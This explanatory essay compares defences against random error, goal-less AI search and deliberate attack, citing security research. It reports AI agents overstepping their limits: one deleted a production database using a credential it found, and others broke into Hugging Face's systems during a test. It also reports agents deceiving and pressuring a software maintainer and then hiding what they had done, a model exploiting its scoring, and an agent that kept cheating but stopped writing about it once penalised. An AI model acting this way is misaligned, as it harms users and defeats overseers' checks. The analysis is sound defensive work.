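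Another test measures how often an agent goes beyond what its users authorised when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. The tendency to overstep therefore doesn't inevitably come with capability. But OpenAI designed this test after a known incident, and as with KataGo, fixing a known weakness may leave similar ones open. A score of 0% on one test also doesn't show that Astra's remaining errors are spread evenly over harmless and harmful actions. To find that out, testers would have to list the actions open to the agent, estimate the damage each would do, and compare the average with the damage from the agent's actual mistakes. None of these studies included that comparison.

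## Can an AI system without harmful goals still search out weak points?

An AI system without harmful goals can still search out weak points, because an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task also tests the safeguards in its path. If the ordinary route is broken and the safeguards block every harmful shortcut their designers thought of, any harmful shortcut that works must be one the designers missed. Because the agent keeps trying routes until one works, it finds such a shortcut far more often than a single random action would, even though it isn't looking for flaws in the safeguards.

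Suppose the safeguards stop 98% of the shortcuts around some obstacle. An employee who tries one shortcut and then asks for help has a 2% chance of getting through. By the exposure formula, an agent that tries 50 has a 64% chance of getting through at least once, even though the safeguards work equally well on every try. An agent that remembers its failures needs fewer tries. If exactly one of 50 shortcuts is open, an agent that guesses at random takes 50 tries on average to find it, while one that doesn't repeat failed shortcuts takes about 25 on average and never more than 50.

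The score S here is whether a route finishes the task. It is connected to damage through access, because broad access helps with almost any task and also makes a credential a weak point. Suppose a project's files contain 20 credentials. Nineteen of them each allow one small job, and the last allows everything. A random pick gets the powerful one 5% of the time. An agent that needs a permission the other nineteen lack, and tries credentials until one works, gets the powerful one every time. That takes 4.3 bits of selection, although nobody ranked the credentials by the harm they could do.

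An agent that reaches a weak point may do no damage there. For example, it might use a powerful credential just to rename a file. To understand an incident, we therefore need to separate how the agent got access from why it then did harm.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depend on. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gave the founder's account the next day.

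The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found the token it needed (a kind of password for programs) in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete volumes. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume containing the production data in nine seconds.

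The agent was searching when it looked for the token, but it deleted the wrong data out of confusion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked. That explanation is weaker evidence than the record of its actions, because a language model can write a plausible account that has little to do with what caused its behaviour. Still, a mistaken guess fits the events much better than a wish to destroy the data.

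The confused agent couldn't have deleted the volume without the token, and if it hadn't been confused, it would at worst have deleted test data. A reliability engineer might multiply the probability that a stray token has too much power by the probability that somebody happens to use it. That second probability is small for a random error but may be close to 1 for an agent looking for a token.

Early accounts disagreed about the loss. Crane wrote that the backups were deleted along with the database, because the hosting company, Railway, kept them in the same volume, and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company later recovered all the data. Railway also kept off-site backups, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue'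 AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane agrees the data was recovered. The harm therefore came from the interruption. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The two sides also disagreed about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab listed narrower types that already existed. But Abdelwahab conceded that this token had the widest possible access and that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

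The safeguards covered only some routes. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes at once. (Railway has since added the delay there too.) Nothing suggests that the agent chose this interface to avoid the delay. Software agents often use such interfaces, and this one lacked the protection Railway had built for people. The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but nothing enforced those instructions.

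### The July deletion

Three months later, another agent destroyed a live database with hardly any search. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the event to 28 July 2026. A developer had asked Claude Opus 5 to work on a personal web project and given it access to the production database. While repairing the database's structure, the agent ran a tool that needs a disposable database because it empties the database before using it. The agent gave the tool the live database's address, and the tool deleted all 22 tables.

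Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the losses included almost 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and ratings. The agent stopped to check for damage, then took the blame and told the developer that the database was destroyed. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. One report in the AI Incident Database dates the event to early August, but Antipov's article appeared on 30 July.

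In these accounts, no safeguard blocked the agent, and it didn't look for extra access. It confused two databases, as a tired programmer might. But even this mistake was more likely to affect some parts of the system than others, because the agent supplied a valid address and had permission to change everything stored there.

The PocketOS agent found access to a weak point on its own and then did damage there by mistake. In the July incident, the developer had already provided access to the weak point, so a mistake alone was enough to cause damage.

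### What happens after a refusal

A security test in July 2026 shows more than either deletion about how long an agent will keep searching when people or safeguards block it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had seven models attempt a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in all against real people and organisations.

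In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete the challenge. Deception was one of the routes it tried, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, which is close to the broken ordinary route described above. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs agents that had the instructions they needed acted the same way.

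Models differed widely in how often they took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs combined. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material that it had left behind. Later agents may therefore need very little searching to use a route that took an earlier one a long time to find.

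Another test that month led to an actual break-in. OpenAI (2026) was measuring the hacking ability of several of its models when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the test answers, and OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. An attacker who wanted to cause harm might well have tried to tamper with those models, because so many people download them. Pursuing the score S led the agents into a sensitive system but gave them no reason to do the most damaging thing there.

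Neither test is a pure example of a goal-less AI, because the testers had told the agents to break into something. The agents' mistake was attacking the wrong systems. AISI also can't say exactly when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Agents doing ordinary office or programming work may give up much sooner. The PocketOS case is better evidence about such work, since nobody had asked that agent to attack anything, but it is only one incident.

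Newer models don't necessarily stay within their limits more reliably. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The same model never overstepped in OpenAI's own test of agents facing difficult tasks, so the improvement in that test evidently didn't carry over to every route a model might try.

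### Training can reward a flaw

Selection can also happen during training. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many tasks, score each attempt, and adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the scoring has a flaw, an attempt that exploits it gets the same reward as one that completes the task.

Suppose a model solves a hard kind of problem in 1 of 100 honest attempts. About one attempt in 10,000 happens to exploit a scoring flaw that always gives full marks. Developers keep the attempts scored as successful and train the model to imitate them. About 1% of those attempts exploit the flaw, so in the next round the model does so about 1% of the time. If the success rate of its honest attempts stays the same, the figure rises to about 50% after the second round and 99% after the third. Real training takes smaller steps, and the model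 also gets better at solving the problems honestly, so the change is usually slower. Still, the model only has to exploit the flaw occasionally by chance for training to make it a habit.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often finished models exploit their scoring in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3, then one of the company's leading models, did so in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. On a second, broader set of tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts, a rate about 40 times lower. METR suggests the difference may be due to o3 being able to see the whole scoring program in the first set. If so, knowledge of the scoring program helps a model find its weak points, much as partial knowledge of a system helps an adversary. Confusion about the task is an unlikely explanation for the exploits, because o3 answered no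 all ten times METR asked whether such a solution matched the user's intentions.

An inflated test score usually does little damage by itself. The larger worry is that a model that has learned to do whatever passes a check will also do so in real work, where the check may be a permission system or a colleague's review. METR's figures come from tests, so they don't show how often this happens outside them.

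### People who choose the target

A person can also give a goal-less AI an aim. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately left a way in.

A model can search out weak points without having any interest in the target. If a person who wants to cause harm replaces the score S with something close to the loss L, the model can find a way to destroy a backup with the same skill it would have used to finish one. The person can also decide how long the search lasts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run of this newer model cost $168. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs.

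### Does AI safety need a security mindset?

AI researchers were already arguing about whether to think like security engineers before agents caused incidents like these. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky contrasts ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, with a security mindset, which means looking for a short argument that the system is safe. A designer with a security mindset rests that argument on as few assumptions as possible, because an unforeseen attack will get in through a false one.

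Yudkowsky thinks AI developers need this second habit even if nobody attacks their systems. In *AI safety mindset*, an essay on the website Arbital, he argues that strong optimization strains a design much as an attacker does. A powerful search covers far more options than its designers can consider, including very strange ones. If a flaw makes one of these strange options score well, the search will tend to find it.

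Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disagreed in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), arguing that machine learning differs too much from computer security for lessons from security to carry over. In Pope's view, security is hard largely because intelligent opponents keep looking for cases that the defence doesn't cover. Training adjusts a model towards whatever its developers reward, with no opponent trying to make them fail or saving a flaw for the worst possible moment.

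Yudkowsky's side can reply that a search can find a flaw without wanting anything. In the example with the scoring flaw, nobody was trying to defeat the developers, but after three rounds the model exploited the flaw almost every time. Training can even get around a defence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second model to read a coding agent's written reasoning, and penalised the agent when that reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The penalty removed only the cheating that the monitor could see. A person who was cheating would have adapted in much the same way, but would have done so deliberately.

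Pope's side can answer that developers control what they reward, so they can repair a scoring flaw once they notice it, and they were free not to penalise the written reasoning. It can also argue that whether a model looks for flaws depends on what training makes it want. Researcher Alex Turner's *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about plans that its mother would rate as hard work. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her. If training produces models like the first child, even a very capable model won't look for flaws in anyone's judgment.

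But training doesn't easily separate the two children, because both get good marks when the mother judges correctly, and the second does better when she makes mistakes. METR's results suggest that o3 sometimes behaved like the second child, most often when it could see how the scoring worked. The results don't rule out Pope's view, since METR found no such exploit in about 70% of attempts at the first set of tasks and more than 99% of attempts at the second.

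Yudkowsky and Pope are closer on one practical point than their dispute suggests. In another Arbital essay, *Nonadversarial principle*, Yudkowsky argues that developers should design systems that never start looking for ways around their safety measures, rather than build systems that do and rely on those measures to hold. The two disagree mostly about how likely that search is to start by itself.

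The agent incidents show that an agent facing an obstacle to its task sometimes searches for weak points even when no opponent directs it, so the lack of an adversary in training isn't enough to make a system safe. Pope is right, though, that an important part of a real attack is missing. An attacker looks for flaws because of the damage they allow, whereas training finds flaws that raise the score and a working agent finds flaws that help with its task. Both can miss a much more dangerous flaw if it doesn't raise the score or help with the task.

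### Five sources of damage compared

Abdelwahab writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. The July agent is an exception, since it stopped and reported what it had done. Persisting after a mistake also differs from persisting after a refusal, since an agent can be good at admitting errors and still be slow to accept a refusal.

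The table compares typical cases. A nurse who shares a password to get through a busy shift behaves more like the agent in the third row than like the person in the second, because the nurse is deliberately working around an obstacle.

| Source of damage | Knowledge | Selection | Number of tries | Access | Persistence after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | None | None | One per fault, with many components exposed | The failed part and whatever depends on it | None, since a fault doesn't respond to a refusal |
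| Human slip | Often good, but wrong about this one action | Little, though slips cluster around a person's usual work | Usually one | Whatever the person's job requires | Low: most people stop or ask |
| Goal-less AI on a task | Whatever it can read, with possible mistakes about what the data is for | By whether a route finishes the task | Often dozens, quickly and cheaply | What its users grant, plus credentials it finds | Varies by model: some stop, others try new routes until the task is done |
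| The same AI directed by an attacker | The same, plus what the attacker knows about the target | By progress towards the attacker's aim | As many as the attacker can pay for, with copies working in parallel | Often little at first, then whatever it gains | High, unless the model's own safeguards make it refuse the attacker |
| Human adversary | Partial at first, growing over days or weeks | By expected damage or profit | Limited by time, skill and the risk of getting caught | Often little at first, but insiders start with more | High: the adversary changes method, waits or picks an easier target |

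## Should defences be planned for chance or for an adversary?

A defender who expects accidents should spend money where it lowers the average loss most, while one who expects an attacker should lower the worst loss the attacker could still cause. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget among several sites in each case, assuming that each unit of money does a fixed amount of good at a given site. The best plan against chance concentrates the money on the sites where each unit does the most good, but the best plan against an attacker spreads it to reduce losses at the most vulnerable sites.

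Suppose a strike on site A would cause a loss of 60, and each unit spent there reduces that loss by 2. A strike on site B would cause a loss of 100, and each unit spent there reduces it by 1. The defender has 20 units, and an accident is equally likely to strike either site.

| Spending | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 on A | 20 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
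| 20 on B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| In proportion to the losses | 45 | 87.5 | 66.25 | 87.5 |

Spending everything on A gives the lowest average loss, but an attacker would strike B and do as much damage as if the defender had spent nothing. Spending everything on B limits the attacker's damage to 80. Dividing the money in proportion, which Golany and colleagues describe as common practice, is not the best plan against either chance or an attacker.

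Against an attacker, the defender should spend on B alone until a strike there would do no more damage than a strike on A, and only then divide money between the two. With 70 units, that means spending 60 on B and 10 on A, so that a strike on either causes a loss of 40. The best plan against chance spends 30 on A and 40 on B, which lowers the average loss to 30 but raises the worst loss to 60.

### How likely does an attacker have to be?

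With the same budget of 20, some strikes may come from an attacker who always picks the worse site, while the rest are accidents. If the attacker's share of strikes is q, the expected loss is 60 + 40q when the money goes to A and 70 + 10q when it goes to B. Spending on B is better if more than a third of strikes come from the attacker.

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, made the same comparison for 47 American urban areas, using estimates of property losses and the $675 million the government gave these areas for security in 2004. In their model, there is some probability that the attacker is strategic, in which case he sees the defences and strikes where the expected loss is greatest. Otherwise he chooses targets with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the defences.

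In one of their cases, the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago and strikes nowhere else. A government that plans for this attacker spends everything on those two cities, which cuts the expected loss from an attack on either to about $7.5 million. But this leaves San Francisco undefended, and a strategic attacker would cause a loss of $57 million there. If the government plans for a strategic attacker instead, it spreads the money over six areas, and the expected loss from an attack on any of them is about $21 million. Planning for the non-strategic attacker is better only if the chance of facing one is above 73%.

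That was the lowest threshold in Shan and Zhuang's 12 main cases. When they varied the budget, the threshold stayed above 58%, though they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. Wrongly assuming a strategic attacker is therefore usually the less harmful mistake in their model. But the model compares strikes that would do equal harm at the same target. In the hospital described earlier, accidents vastly outnumber intrusions but each does far less harm, so the hospital can't choose which to plan for just by counting events.

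### Attackers who respond to defences

A stronger defence can also change how hard an attacker tries. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) found that the attacker may put in more effort to make up for the lower chance of success, or give up because the attack is no longer worthwhile.

A simple formula like theirs shows both effects. Suppose success is worth 100 to the attacker, each unit of effort subtracts 1 from the attacker's gain, and the chance of success is a/(a + d), where a is the effort and d is the strength of the defence. The attacker's expected gain is highest when a = 10√d − d.

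| Defence | Attacker's best effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

If the defender raises the defence from 1 to 4, the attacker's chance of success falls by only 10 percentage points, because the attacker tries harder. It would have fallen to 69% if the attacker's effort had stayed at 9. If the defender raises the defence from 25 to 64, the attacker cuts back, and the chance of success falls to 20%, not the 28% that a defender who ignored the attacker's response would expect.

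An attacker with many possible targets can also move to a less protected one. Zhuang and Bier conclude that hardening large numbers of targets against terrorists is often poor value, which makes protection against natural disasters and measures that help in any emergency relatively more attractive. They exempt intelligence and border security from this conclusion, but suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may have put too much emphasis on terrorism. So a defender who takes attackers seriously may still do best to spend more on protection against accidents.

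### Can analysts estimate the probability of an attack?

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear reactors. They list what could go wrong, then estimate how likely each event is and how much harm it would do. The Department of Homeland Security adopted the method for terrorism, multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences to get an expected loss. In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended this figure as a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They saw no fundamental difference between estimating probabilities for terrorism and for engineered systems.

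Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an estimate can change an attacker's choice, whereas it can't change an earthquake. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might choose the third, because the defender will be ready for the top two and the bottom two seem too likely to fail. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker knew it. A different attacker might try whichever attack the analysts consider most likely to succeed, which would make even a random ranking come true.

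Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the analysts don't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. B looks better for the attacker, so the standard method recommends defending only against B.

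But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. B has a 60% chance of working, and if it won't work, the attacker tries A. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000). Defending against both saves 576,000 (0.72 × 800,000), because it also saves lives in the 12% of cases where B won't work but A does.

This example matters for AI because the calculation doesn't require malice, only that something tries A when B won't work. An agent blocked on one route to finishing its task may do that. By contrast, strong buildings in one city don't make an earthquake more likely in another. Brown and Cox's examples about published rankings apply less well to a goal-less AI, which has no reason to choose a target by how much its defender fears an attack there.

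Past success rates can also mislead a defender about where to add protection. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, type B attacks succeeded more often than type A attacks among both elite attackers (91% against 50%) and ordinary attackers (10% against 5%). Overall, however, A succeeded 46% of the time and B only 11%, and elite attackers made nearly all the successful type A attempts. If a defender relies on the overall rates and strengthens A, and attackers switch to B, the success rate roughly doubles for both groups. Records of AI agents' failures could mislead in the same way if stronger and weaker models attempt different tasks.

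Brown and Cox are less convincing when they suggest that better information for attackers may reduce the threat. About 28% of the time, an attacker who could research both plans would find that neither works and call off the attack. But by Brown and Cox's figures, this attacker would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for one who can't research either plan and tries B.

Brown and Cox reject only some uses of probabilities. They accept that the standard advice would be right in their main example if research could change the attacker's odds only slightly. A single estimate may therefore be good enough for roughly assessing present risk, but it is a poor guide to how an attacker will respond to new defences. To choose defences, they recommend calculating each plan's expected loss across a range of plausible attack probabilities and picking the plan whose highest expected loss is lowest.

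### Random trials and searches for failures

Testers face a similar choice between trying random situations and searching for ones that cause trouble. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods on AI agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The median standing agent fell about once in 110,000 random trials. By the exposure formula, testers would need about 330,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it fall, which is more than the agent's whole training took.

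Agents fail more often early in training, and often in situations similar to those where they fail later, so Uesato and colleagues used the early failures to train a network to predict which starting positions are dangerous. They then drew a batch of random positions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. For the standing agent, this took a median of 33 trials, while random testing took about 3,100 times as many. For the driving agent, it took 5 trials instead of 1,000. All the positions came from the range that the agents would ordinarily meet, so the same failures could have happened by accident.

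Searching for failures makes an agent seem to fail more often than it does in ordinary use, but testers can correct for this. If they test a situation ten times as often as it normally occurs, they count each failure there as a tenth of a failure. With this correction, 15,000 trials estimated the standing agent's failure rate as reliably as 510,000 random trials.

This kind of search can miss failures that look nothing like the earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues also reran the situations in which an agent had failed during training. For one agent trained to stand, this found no failures, although the agent could still fall from other positions. KataGo's extra training had a similar limit.

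Companies that run large online services deliberately cause faults to test whether their systems can cope. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, searched for faults that would stop the Netflix application from starting. Starting it involves dozens of internal services and hundreds of possible points of failure. The team estimated that there were roughly 2^100 possible experiments.

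Their program traced the services that had contributed to a successful start and disabled one. In one experiment, it disabled a stored copy of the video lists, and Netflix rebuilt the lists from other services. This showed that losing the copy alone was harmless, so the program later disabled it only together with one of the services that had replaced it. After just under 200 experiments, the program had covered the possibilities in its model and found 11 new critical failures, several of which needed a combination of faults. The comparison with 2^100 overstates the program's advantage, though, because a random search could have found some of these failures without trying every combination.

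In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon explain that skilled human testers do much the same. They work out everything that supports a good result, then remove it all at once. Random faults seldom do this, so a system with plenty of spares can pass many random tests even though some combination of faults would make it fail.

These studies are from 2016 and 2018, and the agents in the second were far simpler than today's. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. Their search used earlier results to select the next kind of question, but was limited to questions that a participant might naturally ask. It exposed a faulty answer in 7.1% of attempts, compared with 2.9% for random questions.

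That is an improvement of only 2.5 times, partly because failures were already common. If a share p of random tests reveals a failure, no search can find failures more than 1/p times as fast as random testing. The limit is about 34 times for the meeting assistants and 110,000 times for the standing agent. Searching is therefore most valuable for rare failures, which random testing is also most likely to miss.

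Results from other models can also guide a search. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used them to predict which questions a new model would get wrong, and estimated its average performance to within 1% using 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods. This works because models tend to get the same questions wrong, which also makes voting among them less useful.

### What ordinary use can miss

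An AI agent's failure rate in ordinary use can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how it behaves when something blocks its task. The agent described earlier tries 50 shortcuts when blocked and gets past the safeguards 64% of the time. If the permitted route is broken in one task out of 500, the agent gets past the safeguards in about one of every 790 tasks overall.

A company that tries the agent on 1,000 ordinary tasks has a 28% chance of seeing no breach. If it then gives the agent 100,000 tasks a year, it should expect about 127 breaches. Testers who break the permitted route on purpose would have an 87% chance of seeing a breach within two trials. They would still need records of ordinary use to learn how often routes break. Multiplying that frequency by the chance of a breach when a route is broken gives the overall breach rate, much as Uesato and colleagues correct for choosing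 difficult situations.

Repeating a test also matters, because a model will pass five tests in a row about 95% of the time on a prompt that makes it fail 1% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) distinguishes between measuring a model's average failure rate and finding the prompts that can make it fail. For agents, *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a method that groups failures by cause and uses the explanations to design further tests.

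Planning only for a malicious adversary can lead a company to buy the less valuable defence. Suppose its agents make 500 small errors a year, at an average cost of £400 each, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of causing a £5 million loss. One measure would halve the errors and save £100,000 a year on average. Another, at the same price, would prevent the attack and save £50,000 a year on average. A company that looks only at the worst case will buy the second. That may be right if a £5 million loss would bankrupt it, but otherwise the first is the better choice because it saves twice as much on average.

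An adversary's likely targets can also differ from the places where an agent does harm. A company worried about thieves will stop outsiders copying its customer records. An agent trying to free disk space has no use for a copy, but it may delete the records.

### Safeguards against chance, search and attack

Some safeguards work only against chance, because they rely on dangerous faults being rare or independent. To also work against a search, a safeguard has to remove the dangerous option or reduce the loss, whatever led to the action. Brown and Cox recommend designing systems that can withstand many kinds of disruption or recover quickly from them, which helps with accidents, natural disasters and attacks.

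| Safeguard | Random error | Goal-less AI facing an obstacle | Informed adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live copy of the data on a second disk | Survives a disk failure | Repeats a mistaken deletion | Repeats a deliberate deletion |
| Written warning | Prevents some slips | Works only if the agent obeys it | Has almost no effect |
| Narrow permissions | Limit what a mistake can reach | Close many routes, unless the agent finds a stronger credential | Limit what a stolen account can do |
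| Second approval | Catches many slips | Works if a refusal ends the attempt | Works unless the attacker deceives or controls the approver |
| Backup that no working account can delete | Restores lost data | Restores lost data | Restores lost data, but can't undo a theft |

A live copy protects well against a failed disk because two disks rarely fail together. It doesn't protect against a deletion, because the system immediately copies the deletion to the second disk. An ordinary backup does, unless the account that controls the data can also delete the backup. In that case, an off-site backup can still save the data, as it did for PocketOS.

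How well an approval step protects a system depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of harmful requests, so a single mistaken request gets through 5% of the time. If an agent can keep rewording its request, and the reviewer judges each version independently, at least one of 20 versions gets through 64% of the time. Ending the task after three refusals cuts this to 14%. A second copy of the same model is a weak reviewer because it may share the mistake that led to the request.

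Defenders often use several layers of protection, and the best way to divide money among them also depends on the threat. *Modeling Defensive Resource Allocation in Multilayered Systems*, which uses data on school shootings, recommends spending more on the outer layers when the threat is random. Against an attacker, it recommends dividing the money so that no layer is an easier target than another.

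Limiting an agent's permissions can create obstacles that prompt it to search for other routes. An agent with limited access therefore also needs a quick, permitted way to ask for more, and someone available to answer.
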